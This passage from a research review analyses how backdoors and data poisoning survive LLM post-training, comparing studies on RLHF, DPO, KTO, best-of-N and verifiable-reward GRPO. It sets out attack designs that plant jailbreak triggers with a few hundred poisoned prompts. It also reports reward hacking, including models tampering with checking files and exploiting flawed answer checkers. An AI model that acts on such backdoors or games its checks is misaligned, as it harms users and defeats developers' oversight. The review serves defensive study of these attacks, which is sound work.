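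A moderate increase in the reward margin can therefore make a barely visible backdoor dominant, which would fit its sudden appearance at 5%. However, the calculation describes where PPO would end up with unlimited training, and a single epoch may stop far short of that. Rando and Tramèr adjusted the weight of the KL penalty to keep their policies from producing useless text, but did not report how the weight affected the backdoor.

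Their design also makes these explanations hard to separate, because raising the poisoning rate increased both the poisoned labels given to the reward model and the triggered prompts given to the policy. Training a policy against the reward model poisoned at 5%, but with the trigger in only 0.5% of the PPO prompts, could separate them. The reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs was almost the same at 4% poisoning (30.4%) as at 5% (28.2%), yet only the 5% reward model produced a backdoored policy, so accuracy on these pairs is a poor guide to whether the poison will carry over to the policy.

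Rando and Tramèr hypothesize that RLHF resists poison because it already has to tolerate noisy labels, since human annotators often disagree. This does not explain the gap between the two stages very well, because the labels enter training through the reward model, which broke at 0.5% poisoning. Poisoned labels also differ from ordinary noise because they all favor the same behavior whenever the trigger is present.

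### What the experiment assumed

Several features of the setup favored the attacker. Rando and Tramèr reused the same prompts for PPO and did not check for manipulated labels. In the main runs, they also included the poisoned conversations in the SFT data, so the policy had already imitated some harmful responses to triggered prompts before PPO began. The KL penalty then kept the policy near that starting point instead of near a clean one. Rando and Tramèr state that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but their main results do not show whether the threshold would still be 5%.

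However, the labeled responses came from Anthropic's models, not the LLaMA-2 models under attack. A real annotator would see responses from the developer's current model and could adapt the prompts to it. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their attack might behave differently if the data came from the model in training. They also describe RLHF as brittle and dependent on many settings, so the 5% threshold may apply only to their pipeline.

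### Behaviors without a trigger get through more easily

Other attacks on preference data changed the policy at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, but several of them planted always-on behaviors, which is an easier task for the attacker. A reward model that favors long answers does so on every prompt, so every prompt in the PPO stage pushes the policy in the attacker's direction. With a triggered backdoor, the reward model favors harmful answers only on prompts that contain the trigger, so the other 95% don't push the policy that way.

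In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an annotator who can change labels but not prompts or responses. Their attack, RankPoison, flips 5% of the labels in a safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs to make the model write longer answers, which cost more to produce. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO after SFT on clean data. The poisoned policy gave a longer answer than a clean one on 73.1% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. When they instead flipped randomly chosen labels that favored shorter answers, only 57.1% of answers were longer, and the average was 74 tokens.

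The change was larger for a second goal, in which the flipped labels favored responses with exclamation marks. The share of responses that contained them rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. PPO can evidently pass a preference from a poisoned reward model to the policy even when a clean policy rarely shows the behavior, at least if the preference applies to every prompt.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make long answers depend on a trigger, for which they used a common question word. Such a word already occurs in many prompts, so the attacker doesn't have to add it or rely on the developer to reuse the poisoned prompts. The results were much weaker:

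| Labels flipped | Reward model prefers the longer answer, with trigger | Average answer, with trigger | Average answer, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 65 tokens | 62 tokens |
| 5%, chosen at random | 58.6% | 67 tokens | 61 tokens |
| 5%, chosen by RankPoison | 64.8% | 81 tokens | 71 tokens |

Randomly flipping preference labels changed the reward model substantially but barely changed the length of the policy's answers. Rando and Tramèr found the same gap between reward model and policy, but this experiment used a different dataset and a harmless behavior that any policy can produce. A policy does not have to search for longer answers, so a failure to find the behavior cannot fully explain why the poison affected the policy so much less than the reward model.

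RankPoison's choice of labels moved the reward model only a little further but clearly changed the policy. Answers also became longer without the trigger, so this is at best a weak backdoor. RankPoison also requires more access than a single annotator would normally have, because it searches the entire dataset for labels to flip. Wang and colleagues still consider it a limitation that their attack can influence the policy only through the reward model.

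### How often the behavior must already occur

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly the reward model must prefer the planted behavior and how often the policy must already produce it, two of the conditions that Rando and Tramèr had left open. They wanted a model to mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light, which is again an always-on behavior. Their attacker adds new preference pairs, including the text of the responses, and so has more control than an annotator. The added pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. The attacker's preferred responses also went into the SFT data, at rates of 5.1% and 2.3%.

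Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N instead of PPO. In each of three rounds, the policy (Google's FLAN-T5, with 11 billion parameters) generated 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the policy was trained to imitate it by SFT. They counted an attack as successful if the planted mentions became more common from round to round and ended up in at least 10% of responses.

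By this measure they succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. Ten of the twelve positive campaigns ended with the planted mention in at least 95% of responses. Negative mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they stayed at 3% of responses or less. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies the poison, the opposite of what Rando and Tramèr found for low doses.

The attack succeeded whenever more than 5.3% of the policy's responses already contained the planted mention after SFT. With one exception, it failed whenever the reward model preferred planted responses to the original good ones less than 82.8% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would need to target a behavior that the clean policy already shows fairly often. These thresholds come from comparing 24 cases rather than varying one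 factor at a time, so they may not hold for other models or methods.

As with GRPO, a behavior has to appear before training can reward it. The chance that at least one of 32 responses shows it is about 82% at a starting rate of 5.3%, 28% at 1% and 3% at 0.1%. Once it does appear, best-of-N can pick that single response and train on it directly, without a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves. PPO gives a rare response less weight. The two studies can therefore both be right. Reinforcement learning can amplify a behavior that the policy already shows and the reward model scores clearly higher, but it can fail to pick up a behavior that doesn't meet both conditions.

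An earlier attack satisfied both conditions almost automatically. In *BadGPT*, published seven months before Rando and Tramèr's work, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who supplies the reward model and the reinforcement-learning code to an unsuspecting developer. They poisoned 10% of the data for a small reward model and used it to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With the trigger present, the attack success rate was 97.2% for the reward model and 98.4% for the policy after PPO, so the attack did not weaken between the stages. But the policy had only two answers to choose from, so a random guess would have matched the attacker's answer half the time. The experiment shows that the poison can survive PPO, but it provides little evidence about open-ended harmful text.

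### Attacks that avoid the reward model

DPO doesn't use a reward model, so there is no second stage in which the poison could be lost. *AdvBDGen*, an AAAI 2026 paper by Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, describes an attack on DPO. The attacker rewrites prompts and flips the labels but leaves the responses unchanged. A language model paraphrases each poisoned prompt, and the wording of the paraphrase acts as the trigger instead of a fixed word.

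They poisoned between 1% and 5% of about 75,000 training pairs and report effective backdoors from 3%, or about 2,250 pairs. The attack worked on several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At these rates, a fixed phrase worked reliably as a trigger, but prompts rewritten in an informal style did not. A trigger therefore has to be distinct enough for the model to learn. Rando and Tramèr did not encounter this limit because they tested only fixed strings as triggers.

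Pathmanathan and colleagues changed the policy by poisoning a smaller share of the data than Rando and Tramèr did. This does not contradict the dilution view, because under DPO, as under SFT, the policy never has to write a harmful response during training.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, gave the attacker even less access. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote responses up or down, but cannot choose what the model writes. The attacker asks for a response that will sometimes contain the desired falsehood and upvotes it when it does. Zephyr-7B, the model used in most of the experiments, produced the requested falsehood in 68% of trials. The planted behaviors had no trigger.

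Hillel and colleagues mainly used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an imaginary animal, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack. After training on 2,000 items, 10% of them poisoned, it did so 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's prompts. False financial news was easier to plant. The model chose it 34% of the time before the attack and 73% after training on 100 poisoned items and 10,000 ordinary ones.

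The effect was far smaller when the model had to answer in its own words. It mostly went back to its original answers about the imaginary animal and the news. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 items were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. When Hillel and colleagues wrote the false answers directly into the training data, 93% of open-ended answers were false with only 200 poisoned items. The votes had taught the model to give the false claim mainly when given the attacker's unusual prompts, and little of this carried over to plain questions.

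Insecure code was an exception. After 200 poisoned items, the model wrote it in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen an existing habit more easily than it can teach the model a new fact. Baumgärtner and colleagues likewise found that a behavior spreads more easily when the model already produces it.

They also repeated the imaginary-animal experiment with DPO, and the resulting model gave false answers in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended ones. These effects are much weaker than KTO's, though the paper describes them as comparable. The study therefore shows that user votes can alter a policy under KTO, but it provides only slight evidence that they can do so under DPO and none for RLHF with a reward model.

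### A backdoor through PPO at 1%

One study, *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025), contradicts the 5% threshold. Its backdoor is designed to respond to angry language in general rather than to one fixed word. The attacker adds angry sentences to violent requests and flips the labels, at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%. Most of the experiments used DPO, but the team also trained two models with PPO and compared their attack with Rando and Tramèr's trigger word.

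More surprisingly, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the single trigger word used for comparison led Gemma-2B to respond harmfully to 62.5% of violent requests and Llama-3.2-3B to 62.3%. The same trigger had no visible effect on the policy at this rate in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. Dutta and colleagues' angry triggers did about as well, and they also worked when the angry sentences were new to the model, with rates of 57.3% and 65.5%.

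| Study | What the attacker controlled | Poisoning rate | Training method | Trigger | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 0.5–10% | PPO | Yes | Backdoor from about 5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Reward model and training code | 10% | PPO | Yes | Backdoor in a two-way choice |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | 5% | PPO | Both | Longer answers; weak backdoor |
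| Baumgärtner and colleagues | New pairs, including responses | 1% and 4.6% | Best-of-N | No | Changed in 18 of 24 cases |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and labels | 1–5% | DPO | Yes | Backdoor from 3% |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | Mostly 10% | KTO, DPO | No | Mostly in multiple-choice tests |
| Dutta and colleagues | Prompts and labels | 1% and 10% | DPO, PPO | Yes | Backdoor at 1% |

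Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of prompts. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent requests and measured success only on them. Rando and Tramèr's 5% applies to a backdoor that works on any harmful request, and they had already found that an attack on one topic needs less poison. Both studies also included the poisoned data in SFT, so its inclusion there does not explain the difference.

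Without the trained trigger, the two models poisoned with the single word at 1% gave harmful responses to 22.7% and 24.1% of normal inputs. They also gave harmful responses to 42.0% and 43.7% of violent requests followed by angry sentences, which they had never seen paired with flipped labels. Much of the 62% may therefore reflect models that were already fairly likely to answer violent requests, with the trigger word adding roughly 20 percentage points. Raising the poisoning rate tenfold added only about 8 more percentage points.

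A policy that already complies this often produces plenty of harmful responses for the reward model to reinforce. A shortage of such responses could have been one of the main obstacles to the backdoor in Rando and Tramèr's models. The studies also used different models and measures of harm. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge each response, while Rando and Tramèr compared average scores. Dutta and colleagues' results show that 5% is not a general minimum for PPO. Testing whether a universal backdoor can also survive PPO at a 1% poisoning rate would require poisoning harmful requests of all kinds and starting from a policy that reliably refuses them.

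## The case from verifiable rewards that reinforcement learning amplifies rare behavior

In RLHF, little of the poison gets past the reward model when only a small share of the data is poisoned. RLVR has no reward model, so the policy trains directly on the results of the answer check. Guo and colleagues (ACL 2026) used RLVR to plant a universal jailbreak backdoor with 200 poisoned prompts. They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies harmful behavior that safety training had made rare.

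### Rewarding harm through a correct answer checker

The attacker can poison only prompts and reference answers. Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary task, such as a math problem, with a harmful request, and a long instruction serves as the trigger. The attacker designs the prompt so that a model that refuses also leaves the task unanswered and receives a reward of 0 from the checker, while a model that complies can go on to solve the task and receive 1.

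The checker works correctly here, since it rewards only correct answers and does not test for harm. Harmful text becomes more likely because it gets the same advantage as the correct answer in the same rollout. The paper's abstract describes the rewards for refusals as negative, but the lowest reward under this rule is 0. Refusals get a negative advantage only because their reward is below the group's average. If three of eight rollouts comply and solve the task while five refuse, the three get advantages of about +1.29 each and the five about −0.77 each.

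Guo and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and five epochs. They ran the attack on about 8,000 math problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming tasks. The 200 poisoned prompts made up about 2.4%, 1.5% and 2.0% of the three datasets, respectively, so the abstract's "less than 2%" does not hold for math. They list no KL penalty among their settings, whereas Rando and Tramèr used one in their PPO runs.

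### Results on five models

The test requests came from three public benchmarks of harmful requests and did not overlap with those in the poisoned prompts. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained each model on the clean data alone. All figures in the table are percentages for the math dataset:

| Model | Attack success, before training | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Math accuracy, clean / poisoned | Safety score, clean / poisoned |
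|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1 | 13.5 | 74.4 | 62.1 / 63.5 | 32.5 / 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 15.6 | 67.1 | 64.7 / 65.0 | 33.5 / 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1 | 11.2 | 64.3 | 68.5 / 68.1 | 37.1 / 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 25.7 | 73.2 | 21.3 / 21.2 | 28.2 / 27.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 75.7 | 37.9 / 38.1 | 22.6 / 22.1 |

Attack success was similar on the other two datasets, at 60.5% to 72.9% on science and 62.8% to 76.3% on code. The poisoned models learned math as well as the clean ones did.

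The safety score, measured without the trigger, combines tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones. Poisoning lowered the score by no more than 0.6 points on any dataset. Clean training lowered it more, taking Llama3-8B from 27.6% to 22.6%. But the scores are low throughout, even for the original models, and combining the two tests could hide a change in one of them. The results are better evidence that poisoning did little extra harm without the trigger than that these models were safe.

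Guo and colleagues also trained each model on the 200 poisoned prompts alone, which directly tests whether clean data dilutes the backdoor. It did not. Averaged over the five models and three datasets, attack success was 67.5% with the poisoned prompts alone and 69.0% with the clean data added. It was higher with the clean data in 14 of 15 cases. As in the Atari experiments, training on ordinary items probably did little to make the model unlearn the behavior, because the behavior depended on the trigger. In a related test, the attack worked about equally well with clean datasets of different sizes, which bears on whether the number of poisoned samples or their share matters more.

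The backdoor also worked on kinds of requests that were not used to plant it. On one benchmark of harmful agent tasks and another of risky code, the poisoned models' attack success rate was 2.83 times that of the original models.

A separate experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Attack success rose from 22.5% to 84.2% after poisoned math training and to 79.6% after poisoned code training, even though the extra reasoning could have helped the model recognize and reject the harmful request. Math accuracy rose from 58.0% to 71.5%, but without a clean-trained version of this model for comparison, it is unclear whether accuracy would have risen further without the poison.

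Guo and colleagues also claim that longer reasoning amplifies the attack. Their evidence is that it succeeded 83.0% of the time with chains under 500 tokens and 87.0% with chains over 1,500. The difference is small, and they didn't vary the length of the reasoning experimentally, so harmful answers may just take more tokens to write. The results show that a chain of thought didn't protect this small model.

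### How much the trigger does without training

A long instruction can change a model's behavior without any training, which a single trigger word normally cannot. The effect of the poison is therefore the difference between the poisoned model and the original model when both get the trigger. Guo and colleagues provide this comparison for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Benchmark | Original model, no trigger | Original model, with trigger | Poisoned model, with trigger |
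|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 59.0% |
| HarmBench | 23.0% | 31.0% | 64.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 16.9% | 21.4% | 72.0% |
| Average | 14.0% | 23.5% | 65.2% |

The instruction by itself is a weak jailbreak, adding 4.5 to 16 percentage points. Training added another 33.5 to 50.6 points, so most of the effect came from the poison. According to a second automated judge's scores on the same comparison, training added 27 to 39 points.

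Guo and colleagues define attack success as success with the trigger present, but they may have measured the starting rates in their main results without it. The 13.9% they report for this model before training is almost exactly its average without the trigger (14.0%) and well below its average with it (23.5%). If they did measure the starting rates without the trigger, the 51.5-point gap between the clean and poisoned columns for the 7B model includes the effect of the instruction itself, and training contributed closer to 42 points.

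Guo and colleagues state in their abstract that the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73%, which they describe in the paper as the average increase in harmful responses. Their results don't support this figure. Across all 15 combinations of model and dataset, attack success averaged 69.0% after poisoned training and 15.3% after clean training, a gap of 53.7 percentage points. The largest gap for any combination was 65.0 points. The relative increase in the average was about 350%. The 73% figure is close to the attack success rate of the more vulnerable models.

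The success rates also don't measure the share of responses that are harmful. Guo and colleagues sampled eight responses to each test prompt and report Pass@8, which by the usual definition counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the eight is harmful. With a rate of 67.1%, the share of harmful responses could be as low as 13%, if every prompt is equally likely to produce one, or as high as 67.1%, if some prompts always produce them and the others never do. In their plot of harmful behavior, this model's mean score rose from 0.05 to 0.35, which is within that range.

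By the same reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter model's starting rate of 12.1% corresponds to between 1.6% and 12.1% of individual responses. Harmful compliance was therefore probably much rarer at the start than the target action in Breakout, which an untrained agent takes a quarter of the time.

None of the original models was hard to jailbreak. An existing method that rephrases requests persuasively averaged 74.1% on the unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B across the same three benchmarks, more than the backdoor achieved on plain requests. However, an attacker using the backdoor doesn't have to rephrase each request. It remains untested whether 200 prompts would have as much effect on a model that resists ordinary jailbreaks.

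### Why a rare behavior can grow

Under GRPO, a behavior grows when it appears in a group, earns the reward, and has less successful rollouts to compare against. The table works this out for groups of eight and 200 poisoned prompts, assuming that every instance of the behavior earns the reward and nothing else does:

| Chance of the behavior in one rollout | Groups with at least one instance | Such groups in one pass through 200 prompts | Average total positive advantage per group |
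|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 8 | 0.10 |
| 1.6% | 12.1% | 24 | 0.33 |
| 12% | 64.0% | 128 | 1.92 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 199 | 3.71 |

The policy has plenty to learn from in the first pass at 12%, but only eight useful groups at 0.5% and none at zero. If 12.1% is the Pass@8 rate and all prompts are alike, the third row applies, with 24 useful groups. The actual poisoned prompts differed from the test prompts, and Guo and colleagues do not report how often models complied with the poisoned prompts before training.

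The last column shows why growth can feed on itself. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy has only two options, to comply or to refuse, and let $p$ be its probability of complying. A group with $k$ compliant rollouts out of $N$ then raises the log-odds of compliance, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k(N-k)}$, the sum of the positive advantages. While $p$ is small, this sum averages about $21p$ for groups of eight. The log-odds therefore rise at a rate proportional to $p$, and $p$ itself at a rate proportional to $p^2$:

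$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx c\,p^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p(t)} \approx ct$$

Here $t$ is the amount of training, $p_0$ is the starting probability, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of poisoned prompts. The probability of the behavior hardly changes at first, then rises quickly. If the starting probability is ten times lower, this rise takes about ten times as long to begin, which may be longer than the training run. A real policy has many more than two options, so the formula indicates the shape of the growth but not the number of steps.

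The training signal weakens again once compliance is common, because groups in which all eight rollouts succeed produce no advantage. Guo and colleagues' training curves fit this account, with harmful behavior rising gradually while the spread of rewards on the poisoned prompts shrank.

Reinforcement learning makes rare successes more likely even without dividing by the standard deviation, though the division speeds this up. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, would give a single success in eight attempts an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65, so the success would become more likely at about a third of the speed.

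*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) provides a rare direct test of whether reinforcement learning amplifies a behavior that almost never occurs. The study trained models on math with a language model judging correctness and, as a check, included a judge that accepted any answer written without the expected box around it. The exploit took off at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. A policy that had not been seeded with the behavior produced it only 5 times in 76,800 samples (0.0065%) and never started to exploit the judge. That run used eight samples per prompt and no KL penalty, so the exploit failed to take off because the policy had too few examples to learn from, rather than because a constraint held it back.

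Guo and colleagues' own results support this. They screened candidate prompts in two steps before choosing the 200. When they skipped the more important step, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 59.0% to 9.3%, and on the other two benchmarks it fell to about what the trigger achieves on an untrained model. Two hundred prompts therefore sufficed only because they were carefully chosen.

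The starting rate of a behavior does not fully determine how quickly reinforcement learning amplifies it. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when models will begin to exploit flawed rewards, found that a policy with a higher starting rate of such behavior sometimes took much longer to adopt it. The same starting policy also behaved very differently after changes to the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the training tasks. A developer therefore can't conclude that training is safe just because the rate of harmful compliance was low beforehand.

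### Amplification without an attacker

If Guo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, it should also operate when nobody has poisoned the training data. Flawed answer checkers provide many examples. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. They conclude that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to exploit the errors, which it can do only if it produces responses that trigger them often enough for training to reinforce those responses.

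In the clearest example in the review, an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a sound checker. When the error instead favored responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on the exploitable response's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it earned. An error that occurred only half the time gave too small an advantage for the model to exploit.

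Model size can affect whether the behavior appears. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could pass a number puzzle by tampering with the files that define or check it. Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, in up to about 60% of its attempts. Qwen2.5-7B learned to cheat only after SFT on examples of cheating, and reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to about 96%.

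OpenAI reported in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and similar creatures in its metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored responses with creature words higher than responses to the same task without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

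The instruction that sets the Nerdy personality resembles a trigger, since OpenAI applied the reward only when it was present. But during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit further, particularly when it reused the model's own responses as SFT data. Behavior that appears without its trigger could reveal a backdoor. Guo and colleagues' safety scores show no comparable spread, but their models had only one round of training.

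### Random rewards and the dispute over what they amplify

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports amplification even from rewards that carry no information. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of math problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Before this training, 65% of the model's responses reasoned in computer code that nobody executed. Random rewards raised that share to over 90%. Since reasoning in code is associated with better results in this model, accuracy rose as well.

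Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clip, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in one step. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a probability of 50% can gain 10 percentage points before the clip takes effect, while a token at 0.1% can gain only 0.02 points. If so, random rewards favor what a model already does most. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* likewise refers to behaviors that the model "already strongly prefers". The amplified habit started at 65% of responses, so the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning would amplify a behavior found in 1%.

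Shao and colleagues often found no such gains in the Llama3 and OLMo2 families. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Even the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model gained very little. The paper also suggests that a mismatch between the training and test formats may have made the base model's starting accuracy look too low, which would inflate any improvement.

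Some researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. If so, the training brought out answers the model had already learned, much as the attack on verifiable rewards brings out harmful knowledge that safety training left in place. But those answers would be specific to one family of models and one set of problems.

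In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They calculate that the clip provides no useful learning signal under random rewards, although it makes the policy more certain of its outputs. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen's data cannot explain. They propose instead that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by accident. But they cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

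Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the behavior of the starting model explains these differences. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun to train it on more specialized data. Both learned from exactly the same stored responses with exactly the same random rewards, on newly generated math problems that neither could have memorized. Each figure covers 16 runs:

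| Source of the responses | Model trained | Accuracy before training | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the gains depended on what the model had already learned as well as on the content of the rollouts. The averages are much smaller than the best results, which means that random rewards produced large improvements in some runs and little or none in others.

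Two other checkpoints each solved 3.5% of arithmetic problems before training with informative rewards, which were given for correct answers. After training, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. By analogy, two models that comply with harmful requests equally often before an attack could still differ greatly in how easily the attack corrupts them.

An attacker's rewards are not random, so a backdoor does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. The dispute does limit what we can infer about poisoning from experiments with random rewards, because some models strengthen a common habit under almost any reward, while others don't.

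### When reinforcement learning passes over rare responses

Evidence from theorem proving suggests the opposite. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model that writes formal proofs, with software checking every proof exactly. They ranked the correct proofs in each group by initial probability and found that training usually made the common ones more probable but almost never did so for the rarest, even though both earned the same reward.

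The trained model solved more theorems than the original when each had a few attempts per theorem, but fewer when each had hundreds. He and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the optimizer rather than to GRPO's objective, which gives a rare success at least as much weight as a common one. Making two or three updates on each batch of rollouts, instead of one, partly corrected the bias, and so did giving unlikely proofs a larger reward.

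In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) show how sampling alone can have a similar effect. Suppose a rollout earns the reward with probability $\mu$, and a particular rare behavior accounts for a part $\tau$ of that probability. The chance that a group of $N$ rollouts updates the policy but contains no instance of the rare behavior is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

If half of all rollouts succeed and 1% show the rare behavior, 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64 produce an update without containing the rare behavior. Those updates directly reinforce only the more common successes. Since probabilities add up to 1, the rare behavior can become less likely even though it would have earned the reward. Plyusov and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose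 at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a few of them.

The two lines of evidence are compatible if we distinguish a rare text from a rare kind of behavior. A rare proof competes with more common proofs that earn the same reward. Harmful compliance with a poisoned prompt can take many forms, each of them improbable, but rewarding any of them can strengthen the model's tendency not to refuse. Refusal, the main alternative, earns nothing. A rare behavior should therefore become more common when it is the main way to earn the reward and be displaced when there is an easier way.

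Guo and colleagues' prompts mostly remove the easier way to earn the reward, though perhaps not completely. The reward depends only on the task's answer, so a model could also earn it by solving the task and giving a harmless reply to the rest of the prompt. If models sometimes did this, it could help explain why attack success stayed below 80% in all five main models.

The behavior that reinforcement learning amplifies can also depend on the model's size. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on open data and found that PPO, GRPO and a third method each made the model converge on one dominant pattern from its pretraining. Models of different sizes converged on different patterns after training on the same data, so an attack that amplifies one behavior in a small model may not do so in a large one.

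Within the Qwen2.5 family, attack success fell as the models grew, from 74.4% at 3 billion parameters to 67.1% at 7 billion and 64.3% at 14 billion. The order was the same on science and code. These are only three sizes, all small compared with commercial models, and all three models complied with some harmful requests before the attack.

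## Crafted rollouts in training shared with untrusted participants

Guo and colleagues' attacker had to choose prompts carefully because the policy wrote every response. An attacker who can submit rollouts doesn't have this problem. Some projects spread reinforcement learning over computers they don't control, which send back finished responses as text. As long as the final answer is right, a dishonest participant can write anything into that text, much as someone writing an SFT dataset can.

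*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as "essentially robust to preference data poisoning" because it uses no outside preference labels. The claim is correct for poisoned labels, but the paper also assumes that a single trusted provider runs the training. Blagoev and colleagues studied training without such a provider.

### Two systems that trained on outsiders' rollouts

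In reinforcement learning for reasoning models, generating rollouts takes most of the computing power and is easy to divide among many machines. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rollouts from volunteers around the world. The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the company's own training cluster.

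At each step, the volunteers' machines used a recent copy of the policy to write 16 responses to each of 256 math and coding prompts. The company's cluster then updated the policy and sent out the new version. A volunteer's rollouts could therefore affect the central model, but volunteers did not train models on each other's rollouts. They also couldn't choose their prompts, and they had to submit proofs that the right model had generated the text.

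*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes SAPO as a swarm with no central model, in which each node trains its own policy. A node broadcasts some of its questions, along with their reference answers and its rollouts. Other nodes sample from these, score the rollouts with their own checkers, and train on them alongside their own. In training, a node computes each token's probability as if its own policy had written the text, however unlikely that is. The paper mentions that humans could also write rollouts for the swarm, and Blagoev and colleagues' attacker is in the same position.

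In a test with eight 0.5-billion-parameter models, nodes that took half of their training data from others earned 94% more total reward than nodes that trained alone. Amico and colleagues removed a separate reward for correct formatting because the format spread through the swarm almost immediately without it. Sharing could spread unwanted behavior in the same way, since a node that copies successful responses also copies whatever else they contain.

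Neither project is currently much of a target for an attacker. Gensyn, the company behind SAPO, ran an open demonstration with thousands of nodes. It has since paused the system and all the nodes it hosted, according to the *Overview* of its test network. The software is still public, and users can join swarms that community members run, according to Gensyn's *RL Swarm* project page. In the latest version, nodes share rollouts on coding tasks, and a fixed language model predicts whether each answer is correct and sets the reward.

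Prime Intellect trained its next model on a single cluster of 512 GPUs. The announcement, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025), does not mention rollouts from volunteers. According to the announcement, the training tasks came from the company's Environments Hub, a community collection, and the company wants to use a broader set of community environments next. Outsiders may therefore have more influence over its future models through environments than through rollouts.

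### Four attacks on small models

Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing the work. In what they call horizontal training, all participants answer the same prompts, so each one supplies part of every group of rollouts. In vertical training, each participant picks its own prompts and supplies the whole group for each.

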